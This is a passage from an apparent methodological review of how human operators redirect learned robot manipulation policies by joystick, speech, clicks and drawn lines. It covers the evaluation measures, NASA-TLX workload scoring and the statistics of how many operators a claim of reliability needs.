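Handing control back is itself a skill, and this is the best reply to the objection. The policy chooses its actions based on camera images, so moving the arm changes what it does next. In an example from *Assistron*, the robot had opened the drawer and was then told to put the grape in it, but it stayed at the drawer. The person briefly pulled the arm back a little and let go, and the policy went to the grape and did the rest of the task.

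To do this well, a person has to learn where the policy can continue and where it will get stuck again. She also has to recognise when moving the arm isn't enough because the instruction needs to change.

In simulation, researchers could measure whether people have this skill by saving the scene when a person takes over and again when she lets go, then running the policy many times from each saved scene. If the policy completes the task in 10% of runs from where she took over and in 70% from where she let go, she has moved the robot to a much better starting point. Takeovers in which she finishes the task herself shouldn't count, since they leave the policy nothing to do. None of the four studies reports such a comparison. An intervention share of 44% can't replace this comparison, because it could mean several short corrections or one long takeover at the end.

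Researchers could also limit how long people can hold the stick at a time, much as Chen, Bhatia and colleagues made their operator wait between commands. With a three-second limit, for example, a person could still pull the arm away from the drawer but would have to rely on the policy to fetch the grape.

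## Studies of recruited operators who speak, type or draw

A person with a joystick can move a bowl away from a shelf but can't tell the robot that the bowl belongs in the sink. She can do that with words, a click or a drawn line. However, very few studies have let newcomers redirect a learned policy in their own words while the robot is moving. In most published tests, the commands came from experts, people who had also recorded the robot's training data, or people the papers don't describe.

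### A joystick whose directions depend on words

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled study of corrections given in words. Its system, LILAC, uses a person's words to change how a joystick controls the robot.

Moving and turning a gripper takes six numbers per time step, but a joystick has only two axes. LILAC's model looks at the positions of the arm and the objects and at the latest thing the person said. From these it computes two directions, b₁ and b₂, each consisting of six numbers. The arm's motion is then

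motion = z₁ × b₁ + z₂ × b₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the stick's positions along its two axes. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down takes the gripper to the book, and pushing it up and left later takes the book to the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the person may be stuck, because neither direction contains the rotation she needs. When she says "tilt down a little bit", the model computes two new directions, and pushing left now tilts the gripper. Pressing a button cancels the correction.

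When the stick is at rest, z₁ and z₂ are zero and the arm stands still, so the person can take her time choosing her words. Because the robot never acts on its own, the study tested words as an aid to driving an arm, which is easier than redirecting a policy that is already moving a bowl.

The study compared LILAC with LILA, a similar joystick system without corrections, and with a policy that worked from the instruction alone. The participants were twelve students, four of whom had controlled a robot remotely before. After one practice session per method, each student attempted three of five tasks twice with that method, for a total of 72 trials per method. The tasks included opening a drawer by a small knob and sliding a book into a gap with a few millimetres to spare. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks. The differences were significant for grasping an object,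 moving it and completing the task, but not for reaching the object. Participants also rated LILAC significantly higher on six of seven questions, including ease of use and willingness to use it again.

We can learn little from the comparison with the autonomous policy, because all three methods learned from the same 50 or so demonstrations, far fewer than an autonomous policy usually needs. The comparison with LILA is fairer, but Cui and colleagues point out that some participants soon abandoned the controls they got from the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving the gripper along one axis at a time. An ordinary joystick also allows that, but the study didn't test one.

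### Who has given the commands since then

Later systems use policies that act on their own. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot with two policies. Every four seconds, the first selects a short command based on the scene, and the second carries it out. A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a command, such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the first policy's command. The table shows success at successive stages of three tasks, with 20 trials per evaluation. The gains are ranges across the stages.

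| Task | Robot alone | Gain with spoken corrections | Gain after retraining on the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack one, two, three items into a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Fill a bag with one, two, three ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Pick up plate and sponge, then wipe off 12 sweets | 85%, 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

These rates are imprecise, since 10 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%. Still, the gains appear in all three tasks and seem to depend on choosing commands in response to the scene. When the researchers replaced the command-picking policy with a fixed list of the best commands they had observed, success fell to as much as 30 points below the rate of the robot alone.

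The operators had no background in computer science or robotics research, which Shi, Hu and colleagues take as a sign that non-experts could use the system. But the same operators had recorded the training data, saying each skill aloud before performing it, and these phrases became the labels from which the policy learned. A newcomer wouldn't have the advantage of correcting a robot trained on their own phrases.

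*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to pick the commands. The model can interpret requests such as "I'm allergic to pickles" and interruptions such as "that's not trash". To train it, the researchers used another AI model to generate requests that might have led to the recorded movements. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged how often the chosen commands fitted the request and the scene, and how many objects ended up in the right place. The first measure was over 40% higher on average than when GPT-4o picked the commands. The paper mentions no recruited users, so these results concern requests that the researchers thought of testing, and newcomers might ask for other things.

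In both studies, a person's commands were also used to estimate the best the robot could do. Shi, Hu and colleagues found that the robot was "far from perfect" even with spoken corrections, and concluded that the main limit was the policy carrying out the commands. In *Hi Robot*, the robot carried out an expert's typed commands almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison, but a newcomer's phrasing affects the result more when the robot can do nearly everything it is told.

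Ai and colleagues describe verbal coaching, in which a person talks a robot running π0.7 through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one subtask at a time. The researchers can then use the recorded commands to train a high-level policy that issues them without the person. They don't say who the coach is when they introduce the method. If the robot then loads the air fryer by itself, the coach must have found commands that work. To judge whether other people could find them, we would also need to know how many attempts the coach made and how well the coach knew the robot.

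The clearest test with newcomers is *Assistron*, whose participants chose their own words and completed few subtasks by voice alone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) recruited 12 people from a university pool. They watched the robot's current movement in simulation next to a goal movement, such as one that keeps a cup of coffee away from electronics, then typed corrections in their own words. Showing the goal is a good way to elicit natural language, because a written goal would suggest a wording. But participants gave their corrections after watching a movement, and the corrections updated the robot's internal representation of the task, so the study is more about teaching a preference than about steering a robot partway through a task.

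### Points and drawn lines

In the main steering test by Zou and colleagues, the robot had to put bread into a pot, the left toaster or the right toaster. Every training recording had the same text whatever the target, so the policy could not learn which words go with which target. People instead chose the target with a point, a drawn path or a rough direction.

In the simplest version of the method, once the small model has drafted a movement from this input, the policy starts its computation from

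start = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × random noise

and refines the result. If γ is 0, the robot executes the draft unchanged, and if γ is 1, the policy ignores it. The system raises γ from one action chunk to the next, so a single drawn line can guide several chunks before the policy is fully in charge again. Suppose γ takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the robot executes half a second of each chunk. The line then has some influence for two seconds. After that, a policy that prefers the left toaster may turn back towards it if the arm isn't yet close enough to the right one. People gave between two and five inputs per trial on average, depending on the policy and the target.

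The draft has to be strong enough to change what the policy does but not so strong that the movement fails. Zou and colleagues compare their system with an earlier method, inference-time policy steering, which steers the policy's computation towards a click or a sketch without retraining. Its developers tested it by having a person sketch in virtual reality which block a simulated arm should move next.

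| How the sketch was used | Arm chose the intended block | Arm moved a block successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the closest of the policy's own plans | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pull towards the sketch, early steps of the computation only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Pull towards the sketch throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |

With the strongest pull, the arm nearly always headed for the right block but almost never moved it. A study that measured only whether the robot obeyed would have ranked this method first. The developers also tried the method on a real arm in a toy kitchen, where a click could send a bowl to the microwave or the sink. Clicking raised the rate of obedient and successful actions by 21% over letting the policy choose at random. Pushing the arm by hand to make it switch often caused failures. The developers left a full user study for later, so we can't judge from these numbers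 how newcomers would do.

### What goes wrong with words

People leave things out when they give instructions. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed participants videos of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Xu and Wu break each task into steps, and each step into an action, an object and a destination. For example, putting a yellow mug in one bin and a blue cup in another has two steps and six components. The instruction "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" contains only four of the six, because it omits both destinations, and it describes the two steps as one.

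As tasks got longer, participants compressed their instructions more and relied more on what the listener could see. Xu and Wu then gave three policies, including π0.5, artificial instructions with the same kinds of omissions. The policies performed comparatively well with descriptions that depend on the scene, such as "the bin on the left". They performed much worse when the instructions left out part of the task or did not spell out the separate steps. So a newcomer who doesn't know which word the robot recognizes for an object may do fairly well by describing it, but "put that away" is likely to fail.

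Even with complete instructions, the policies were more reliable when they received the steps one at a time and when the arm started each step from its usual resting position. Someone who redirects the bowl halfway to the shelf can give one step at a time, but the arm won't be in its resting position. Xu and Wu's participants were also writing for a human and never saw a robot fail. People may be more explicit with a robot, particularly after it has misinterpreted an instruction.

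The meaning of a direction can depend on who is speaking. Cui and colleagues found that some participants used "rotate" and "tilt" from their own point of view and others from the robot's. If the person faces the robot, left and right are swapped, as are forward and back, but up and down are not. An operator may therefore conclude that the robot understands "up" but not "left". The commands in *Yell At Your Robot* include "move the left arm towards me", which is clear enough if the speaker sits where the operators sat during recording, but means the opposite direction if the speaker is across the table. An arrow drawn on the camera image avoids this problem because the image is the same for everyone.

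Corrections can also refer to earlier ones, as in "no, the other way" or "undo that". LILAC can't interpret these because it processes each utterance by itself. Cui and colleagues describe these problems but don't count how often they occurred. Counts would show whether it matters more to agree on a viewpoint for directions or to give the model a memory of the conversation so it can interpret references to earlier corrections.

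Finally, a person often can't tell whether the robot misunderstood her or can't do what she asked. Suppose she says "put it in the sink" and the arm keeps moving towards the shelf. The robot may have misheard "sink" as "link", the policy may have ignored the words, or it may be unable to reach the sink from there. She should repeat herself in the first case, rephrase in the second and take over in the third, but the movement looks the same in all three. In a small real-robot test in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, one policy made the same motion whatever the instruction and never succeeded. Rephrasing would have been pointless, but someone who saw only one attempt couldn't have known that.

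Spoken replies from the robot could help operators. The training data for *VITA-E* (2025), a system that listens and speaks while it acts, includes replies to requests that the robot can't carry out. *Hi Robot* can confirm a request aloud before acting, but Shi, Ichter and colleagues note that the model choosing the commands learns what the model executing them can do only from its training examples. A reply such as "Sure, I'll put it in the sink" therefore shows that the robot interpreted the request correctly, but not that it can carry it out. Displaying the chosen command on a screen would be similarly useful. If an operator asks the robot to put a bowl in the sink and the screen reads "put bowl on shelf", the robot misinterpreted the request. If the screen reads "put bowl in sink" but the arm heads for the shelf, the problem is in the movement. None of these studies seems to have tested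 whether such feedback helps newcomers choose a better next step.

### How far the arm moves while someone speaks

The robot usually keeps moving while the operator speaks. The times below are invented but plausible. They assume one computation takes 0.2 seconds and the robot executes 0.5 seconds of each chunk, so a new instruction waits 0.45 seconds on average. The word "stop" halts the motors without going through the policy.

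| | "No, put it in the sink" | "Stop" | Click on the sink | Joystick nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Decide and begin | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Speak, or move the pointer | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | – |
| Detect the end of speech and transcribe it | 0.8 s | 0.5 s | – | – |
| Reach the robot's movement | 0.45 s | – | 0.45 s | 0.05 s |
| Total | 3.55 s | 1.7 s | 2.35 s | 0.85 s |
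| Distance at 25 cm per second | 89 cm | 43 cm | 59 cm | 21 cm |
| Distance at 10 cm per second | 36 cm | 17 cm | 24 cm | 9 cm |

An input arrives in time if the remaining distance divided by the arm's speed is greater than the total delay. If the bowl is 60 centimetres from the shelf and moving at 25 centimetres a second, the person has 2.4 seconds. The full sentence arrives too late, the click barely arrives in time, and "stop" and the nudge leave some margin. At 10 centimetres a second, the person has 6 seconds, and every channel is fast enough.

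A late correction is a bigger problem when the mistake can't be undone, such as sweeping a glass off the counter, than when the robot can pick the bowl up from the shelf again. In tasks with irreversible steps, the operators in *Yell At Your Robot* sometimes corrected the robot in advance, for instance by telling it to change the angle of the scoop before it could pour nuts onto the table. Newcomers may lack the foresight to do this.

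Most of the delay in the first column comes from the person and the speech recognition, so even if the robot reacted instantly to the transcribed sentence, the total would fall only from 3.55 to 3.1 seconds. Saying "stop" first helps much more, because the arm then waits while the person decides what to say, and the length of the sentence no longer matters. This is presumably one reason Shi, Hu and colleagues chose that procedure. If a correction had to wait for the robot's next decision point, and these came every four seconds, it would take another two seconds on average. *Hi Robot* avoids most of this wait because it chooses a new command as soon as it receives a new utterance.

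Speech works worst for guiding a continuous movement. One of the objects in the bag-packing task fits with about 2 millimetres to spare. With a delay of 3.55 seconds, a spoken command could stop a sliding gripper within 2 millimetres of the right spot only if the gripper moved at about half a millimetre a second at most. A nudge would allow about 2.4 millimetres a second. Spoken corrections can still work for fine adjustments if "a bit to the left" triggers one short movement and the arm then waits. The precision then depends on how far the policy moves the arm for "a bit".

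A nudge doesn't change the instruction, so a sensible interface would let people stop or nudge the arm first and then tell it about the sink.

### Free wording or a list of commands

Some studies let people say whatever they like, others teach them a list of commands beforehand, and many fall somewhere in between. *MolmoAct*, for example, collected instructions from 10 participants but let them vary only the verbs, nouns and adjectives. LILAC's users could say anything, but the system replaced each utterance with the most similar phrase in its training data. This protects the model from small differences in wording. However, the lookup always returns a phrase, so a request with no counterpart in the data may trigger an unrelated command.

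When operators choose their own words, the success rate reflects the whole process, from what they think of saying to what the robot does. This is the right measure for a robot that visitors or new owners will use without instruction, though poor results may overstate the problem if two minutes of teaching would fix it. When operators are taught a list of commands, the success rate shows whether they can remember the commands, choose a suitable one in time and get the intended response, but it applies only to people who have had the same lesson.

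No published study seems to have compared free wording with a taught list, using recruited operators and the same moving robot. The closest evidence concerns the opening instruction, where automatically rewording people's phrases into a policy's familiar vocabulary modestly improved success. Xu and Wu's results suggest that a newcomer could learn a single rule instead of a list: name the action, the object and the destination, and ask for one step at a time. A study could compare no advice, this rule and a full list. If the rule works as well as the list, people don't need to memorise the robot's vocabulary, which would matter most for robots with hundreds of skills. The training data for packing a bag alone contained about 1,200 different phrases.

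Researchers can also use recordings from a free-wording study to estimate how much the wording mattered, if the study runs in simulation and saves the scene at each correction. Suppose people give 100 spoken corrections and 40 fail. When researchers restate those 40 in the policy's vocabulary and rerun them from the saved scenes, 25 succeed. Some would have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the researchers also rerun the 40 with their original wording, and 8 succeed. The difference suggests that wording caused about 17 of the 40 failures. Of the 15 that failed even when restated, some may have needed a better command at that moment, and others may be corrections the policy can't carry out under any command.

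## What to record, and how many operators a claim of reliability needs

To work out why a correction failed, researchers need to know what the operator wanted, what command she gave, when she gave it and what the scene looked like at that moment. If they log all of this and record the arm's movements, they can compute most of the measures needed to support a claim about steering.

### Eight measures

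| Measure | How to compute it | What misleads if it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the stated goal | Trials that end in the goal on record before the operator acted, divided by all trials | The policy might have got there unaided, or the operator by hand |
| First-command success | Goals reached after a single command, divided by all goals attempted | A second try may be cheap and nearly always work |
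| Commands per success | All commands, including those in failed trials, divided by the number of successes | One long takeover counts as one command |
| Delay to changed motion | Time from the start of a command until the arm leaves the course it would have taken | The arm may turn quickly in the wrong direction |
| Intervention share | Time spent giving input, divided by total time | It is also low if the operator misses a mistake or gives up |
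| Recovery | Wrong moves after which the operator still reaches the goal, divided by all wrong moves | Skilled operators prevent the easy mistakes |
| Unwanted side effects | Trials with a collision, a drop or a disturbed object, divided by all trials | A robot that does nothing causes none |
| Correct predictions | Commands whose effect the operator foresaw, divided by all commands she was asked about | A robot that ignores every command is easy to predict |

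The goal has to be recorded before the operator sees the result, because people may adjust their goal to match it. An experimenter can show the operator a picture of the goal, or use a card to tell her halfway through the trial that the bowl is dirty. Fixing the targets in advance also lets software compute many of the measures. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of shared autonomy with 25 participants, computed such measures from logs of the robot's state, the joystick inputs and the intent that the system had inferred.

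The type of failure is also worth recording. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), which presents another way of sharing control of an arm, reports time-outs separately from "unmatched" trials, presumably those in which the robot did something other than what the person intended. More time might have turned some of the time-outs into successes, but probably not the unmatched trials.

Joystick input needs a rule for what counts as one command, such as treating all input as a single command until the stick has been at rest for a second. Commands from failed trials must be counted too. If six of ten trials succeed after two commands each and the other four fail after eight each, counting only the successful trials gives 2 commands per success, while counting all ten gives 44 commands for six successes, or about 7.3 per success.

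Delay is harder to measure because researchers need to know what the arm would have done without the command. In simulation, they can save the scene when the command starts, rerun it several times without the command, and measure how long the commanded path takes to leave the range of those reruns. On a real arm, they need uncommanded runs from closely matched scenes. If a command never changes the motion, there is no delay to measure. Researchers need to report the share of such commands separately, because otherwise a policy that ignores most commands but reacts at once to the rest would look fast.

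*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the evaluator record side effects by answering a list of yes-or-no questions during each trial, such as whether the robot collided with anything. In the paper's example, two robot arms flip and serve a pancake. One policy succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and had a collision in 2 of the 17. Another had no collisions in 23 trials but succeeded in only 4.

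Recovery rates can make a skilled operator look worse than a newcomer. The skilled operator prevents most simple mistakes, so the ones that remain are mostly difficult, and she may recover from a smaller share. Researchers can avoid this by causing the same mistake in every operator's trial, for example by having a script send the arm to the wrong cup.

To test predictions, the experimenter can pause the robot after the operator has chosen a command and ask the operator for the probability p that it will work. The error is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the command works and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives an average error of 0.25, so an operator who understands the robot should have a lower one. The pause gives people time to think, which could improve their steering, so these questions belong in separate trials from those that measure steering. Asking for predictions tests more than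 a questionnaire can, because a person can confidently agree with a statement like the one participants rated in *BlenDAgger*, "I knew when the robot needed to be corrected", and be wrong.

### Completion time

Many studies average completion time over successful trials only. By this measure, full autonomy was the fastest method in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, although it rarely succeeded. The policy finished the few trials that happened to suit it, and the slow or hopeless ones dropped out of the average. We can put them back by counting each failure as the full time limit, which was 30 seconds:

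average time = success rate × time per success + failure rate × 30 seconds

| Method in simulation | Success | Time, successes only | Time, failures counted as 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 13.3 s | 28.6 s |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 23.2 s | 27.0 s |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 17.8 s | 24.6 s |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 21.4 s | 24.4 s |
| Agreement-weighted | 75.0% | 20.3 s | 22.7 s |

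The last column is approximate, because the published times may be averages over people rather than trials. Still, full autonomy moves from fastest to slowest, and equal blending is no longer ahead of the other two steering rules. *Robot Trajectron V3* excludes failed trials from its comparisons of time, joystick input and path length, so those comparisons need the same caution.

### How NASA-TLX works

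People can succeed at steering and still find it exhausting. The usual questionnaire for measuring this workload, NASA-TLX, comes from aviation research. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the 1988 chapter by Hart and Staveland that introduced it, defines workload as the burden on a person of achieving a certain level of performance, so workload depends on the person as well as the task.

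Participants give ratings on six scales, each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The table shows invented ratings for one person who steered a robot by voice and by joystick.

| Scale | What it asks | Voice | Joystick | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 60 | 70 | 3 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 70 | 60 | 2 |
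| Performance | How successful she felt, from good (0) to poor (100) | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work for that result | 50 | 90 | 1 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Raw score | | 60 | 60 | |
| Weighted score | | 76 | 47 | |

The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the participant also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, so

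weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Here the two interfaces have the same raw score, but the joystick is physically tiring, while the voice interface takes little physical effort and is very frustrating. In *Assistron*, voice commands alone similarly required the least physical effort of the three conditions and caused the most frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a total score can hide which factor is responsible. Researchers should therefore publish the six ratings along with the total.

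It isn't clear that the weights help. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, point out that a scale the person never picks drops out, while the most important scale can't count for more than a third. They describe raw scoring as the recommended method today. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores, and says the raw scores were more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive, depending on the study. Papers at least have to state which method they used. Zhou and colleagues used raw scores and *BlenDAgger* used weighted ones, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

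### What NASA-TLX scores can't tell us

The performance scale causes two problems in steering studies. People use it to rate how successful they felt, so a system that succeeds more often gets a lower workload score even if it is just as demanding to use. A 40-point improvement on this scale alone lowers the raw score by almost 7 points. The scale also runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high, so people may mark the wrong end. Someone who means 10 and marks 90 adds 13 points to her raw score, as much as the average difference between teleoperation and the agreement-weighted rule on Zhou and colleagues' real arm.

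Percentage changes in the score are misleading too. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in workload. The scale also has no natural zero, since people who only had to wait scored 12 and 15 in two samples that Babaei and colleagues mention. The 28% drop in score that Zhou and colleagues use to summarise their real-arm result therefore doesn't mean that workload fell by 28%.

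Hart also points out that there is no agreed score at which workload becomes too high. She warns that ratings depend on what people did just before. A person who has just struggled with an unhelpful policy may rate the next method as easy. Watching for rare events can also be very demanding because it is boring. This matters for steering because an operator who touches the joystick 14% of the time may have to watch the robot for the other 86%.

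Researchers dispute whether the questionnaire works at all outside aviation. Babaei and colleagues had 100 people do text-entry tasks of different difficulty and found little evidence that NASA-TLX was sensitive to the differences or agreed with a newer workload questionnaire. Steering a robot differs a lot from typing, so this result is a reason for caution rather than conclusive evidence. They also reviewed 75 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and found that only 14 stated that they used raw scores and 2 that they used weighted ones. It is also unclear whether ratings differ between computer and paper forms. According to Babaei and colleagues, an earlier study by Noyes and Bruneau found higher ratings on a computer, but *Investigating the Task Load* describes that study as finding comparable workload. Using the same form in every condition keeps any such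 difference from affecting the comparison.

### Ratings of control and trust

Researchers also ask people whether they felt in control and trusted the robot. A typical question is "How much X did you feel when using method Y?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7, as in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026).

The answers can differ from performance, and a faster system is not an improvement if its intended users don't want to use it. The two differed for *Assistron*'s participants and for the man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' case study, who preferred the slower method. Zhou and colleagues relate his preference to an earlier study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

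The display may matter as well. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, about 88% of participants preferred an interface with visual or auditory feedback over both plain teleoperation and shared autonomy without feedback. If only one condition in a study has a helpful display, a difference in ratings may come from the display rather than the steering method.

High trust is only good if the robot reliably follows instructions. Researchers can ask an operator, "In how many of the next ten trials will the robot do what you tell it?" and compare her answer with what happens. If she says nine and the robot does it in only five, she trusts the robot too much and may look away when she shouldn't.

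Researchers who combine several questions into one rating should check that the answers correlate. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. Babaei and colleagues use 0.7 as the minimum. *BlenDAgger* reports values between 0.77 and 0.83 for three of its ratings but only 0.48 for whether the robot helped people give corrections, so this last rating may mix different opinions.

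### Why 84 trials can be worth 42

Ordinary formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate assume that trials are independent, but trials by the same person usually aren't. If the robot misunderstands someone's accent in the first trial, it will probably misunderstand it again in the sixth.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's trials are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than trials by different people, and 1 if everyone either always succeeds or always fails. With m trials per person, the variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

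design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

A study about the size of Zhou and colleagues' might have 14 operators, 6 trials each and a success rate of 77%. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 84 trials carry as much information as 42 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 42), or about 13 percentage points. It would be about 9 points if all 84 trials were independent.

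| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84 | ±9 points |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 67 | ±10 points |
| 0.2 | 2 | 42 | ±13 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 24 | ±17 points |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | ±22 points |

The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, but readers could estimate ρ themselves if papers published each operator's number of successes. The true margin is slightly wider than the one in the table, because 14 people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ.

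Extra trials by the same people help less and less. The effective number of trials from 14 people can't exceed 14/ρ, which is 70 here, however many trials each person does. Recruiting 28 people for 6 trials each gives 84.

Differences in skill between people affect a comparison of two methods less if everyone uses both, because a person's general skill raises or lowers both results. Zhou and colleagues compared steering with teleoperation this way, person by person. For the comparison with full autonomy, they used Fisher's exact test, which treats all trials as independent. That assumption is unlikely to have changed the conclusion, at least on the real arm, because the gap was so large.

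Starting scenes cause the same problem. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting scenes, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the scenes and mostly failed from a fourth, so repeating a scene gave little information about how they would do from new scenes.

### A model with people in it

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle people, scenes and practice together. In its simplest useful form, it is

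log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × steering + β₂ × trial number + u(person) + w(scene)

Here p is the chance that a particular person succeeds in a particular trial. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%. Because the log-odds can take any value, the terms on the right can add up to any number and p will still be between 0 and 1.

- β₀ is the starting level for a typical person without steering.
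- β₁ is the change due to steering, where "steering" is 1 in the steering condition and 0 in the comparison condition.
- β₂ is the improvement or fatigue from one trial to the next.
- u(person) says how much better or worse this person is than a typical one.
- w(scene) does the same for the starting scene.

Researchers assume that u and w follow bell curves centered on zero and estimate the width of each curve. If some people benefit from steering more than others, researchers can add a second term for each person that applies only in the steering condition.

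The variation between people matters as much as the average. Suppose a typical person's log-odds of success with steering are 1.5, which is a success rate of 82%, and the standard deviation between people is 1. Someone one standard deviation below the typical person succeeds 62% of the time, and someone one above succeeds 92% of the time. The average success rate is about 78%, but only about a quarter of people would succeed at least 90% of the time, and about 7% would fail more often than they succeed.

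Fourteen people are too few to estimate the width of the bell curve well. The curve also fits badly if most people have no trouble and a few are completely stuck, so a plot of every operator's results should accompany the model.

### From a good average to nearly everyone

To claim that nearly everyone can steer a policy, a study needs a standard that each operator passes or fails, such as reaching at least 8 of 10 goals.

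Let q be the share of all prospective users who would pass. If the operators are a random sample of them, the chance that all n operators pass is qⁿ. Values of q for which this chance is below 5% don't fit the result, so the 95% lower bound is the q for which qⁿ = 0.05:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Operators | All pass | All but one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65% | 48% |
| 14 | 81% | 70% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
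| 59 | 95% | 92% |

So even if all 14 operators pass, almost one in five users might still fail. The second column uses the same reasoning but adds the chance that exactly one operator fails.

The bound depends on several assumptions. The operators have to resemble the intended users, which is doubtful for samples such as the 16 male students aged 20 to 30 in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. The operators must not influence each other, for example by swapping tips. The researchers have to set the standard before seeing any results and count everyone who took part.

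The bound also refers to passing the test, which is a weaker property than being reliable. A person who succeeds 70% of the time in the long run still has a 38% chance of reaching at least 8 of 10 goals. By the same formula, showing that one person succeeds at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row, and even someone with a true rate of 99% would manage that only 55% of the time.

A strict standard can also fail good operators. Suppose everyone's true success rate is 95% and the standard is 9 of 10. Each person then has a 91% chance of passing, but the chance that all 29 pass is only 7%. With a standard of 8 of 10, it rises to 72%. A larger study can allow one failure and improve those odds further. If at most one of 46 operators fails, the lower bound is still 90%, and operators with a true rate of 95% have a 90% chance of producing that result under the 8 of 10 standard.

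### How many people studies recruit

The joystick and keyboard studies had 7 to 17 participants, somewhat fewer than is usual in neighbouring fields. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 for user studies at venues such as CHI, with a quarter of studies above 46. Reviews of research on personality and robots found higher averages, 44.7 in *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) and 60 in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020). The standard deviation in the second review was about 75, so a few very large studies probably raised its average.

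The usual number of participants is a poor guide to how many a study needs. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* calculated in advance that 30 to 37 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a weak shared preference between AI systems, then recruited 50 per group. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) did its calculation afterwards, using 1,000 simulated samples, and found that experiments with 25 participants would clearly support one of its hypotheses only 41% of the time. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), which examines how people react to a robot's behaviour, needed an estimated 22 people for one comparison and 6,902 for another, because the second effect was tiny.

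Researchers can use the mixed-effects model to choose how many operators to recruit. They assume a benefit of steering and a spread between people, simulate a thousand studies, and count how many detect the benefit. Detecting an average benefit may take far fewer people than showing that nearly everyone can steer, so researchers should recruit the larger number.

### A protocol

Suppose researchers want to show that at least 90% of newcomers can reach at least 8 of 10 goals by steering. They recruit 46 people and allow one of them to fall short. At two hours per person, as in *BlenDAgger*, the study would take 92 hours.

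Someone outside the lab proposes the goals, including changes of mind halfway through a task. For each goal, an expert looks for a command that achieves it from the same scene the operator will face, then repeats that command in new trials. The study keeps the goals whose commands work nearly every time and reports how many it dropped, since those count toward the producibility gap. Studies that compare policies usually choose harder tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) aimed for tasks with a success rate of around 50%, where differences between policies show up best. In a reliability study, almost every operator would fall short on such tasks, however well they chose their commands. Even if the best commands worked 90% of the time and every operator always chose them, there would be only a 16% chance that at most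 one of 46 people achieved fewer than 8 of 10 goals.

Operators do one block of trials with steering and one with teleoperation, using the same controller where possible and a generous time limit. The goals rotate so that each one appears equally often in both blocks. Half the operators start with steering and half with teleoperation, which balances the effects of practice but doesn't remove them. Those who start with teleoperation will already know the arm when they begin to steer, so the results for the two halves should also be reported separately. Two more conditions need no participants. In one, the policy runs alone with the final goal from the start, and in the other, it receives inputs replayed from another operator's trial.

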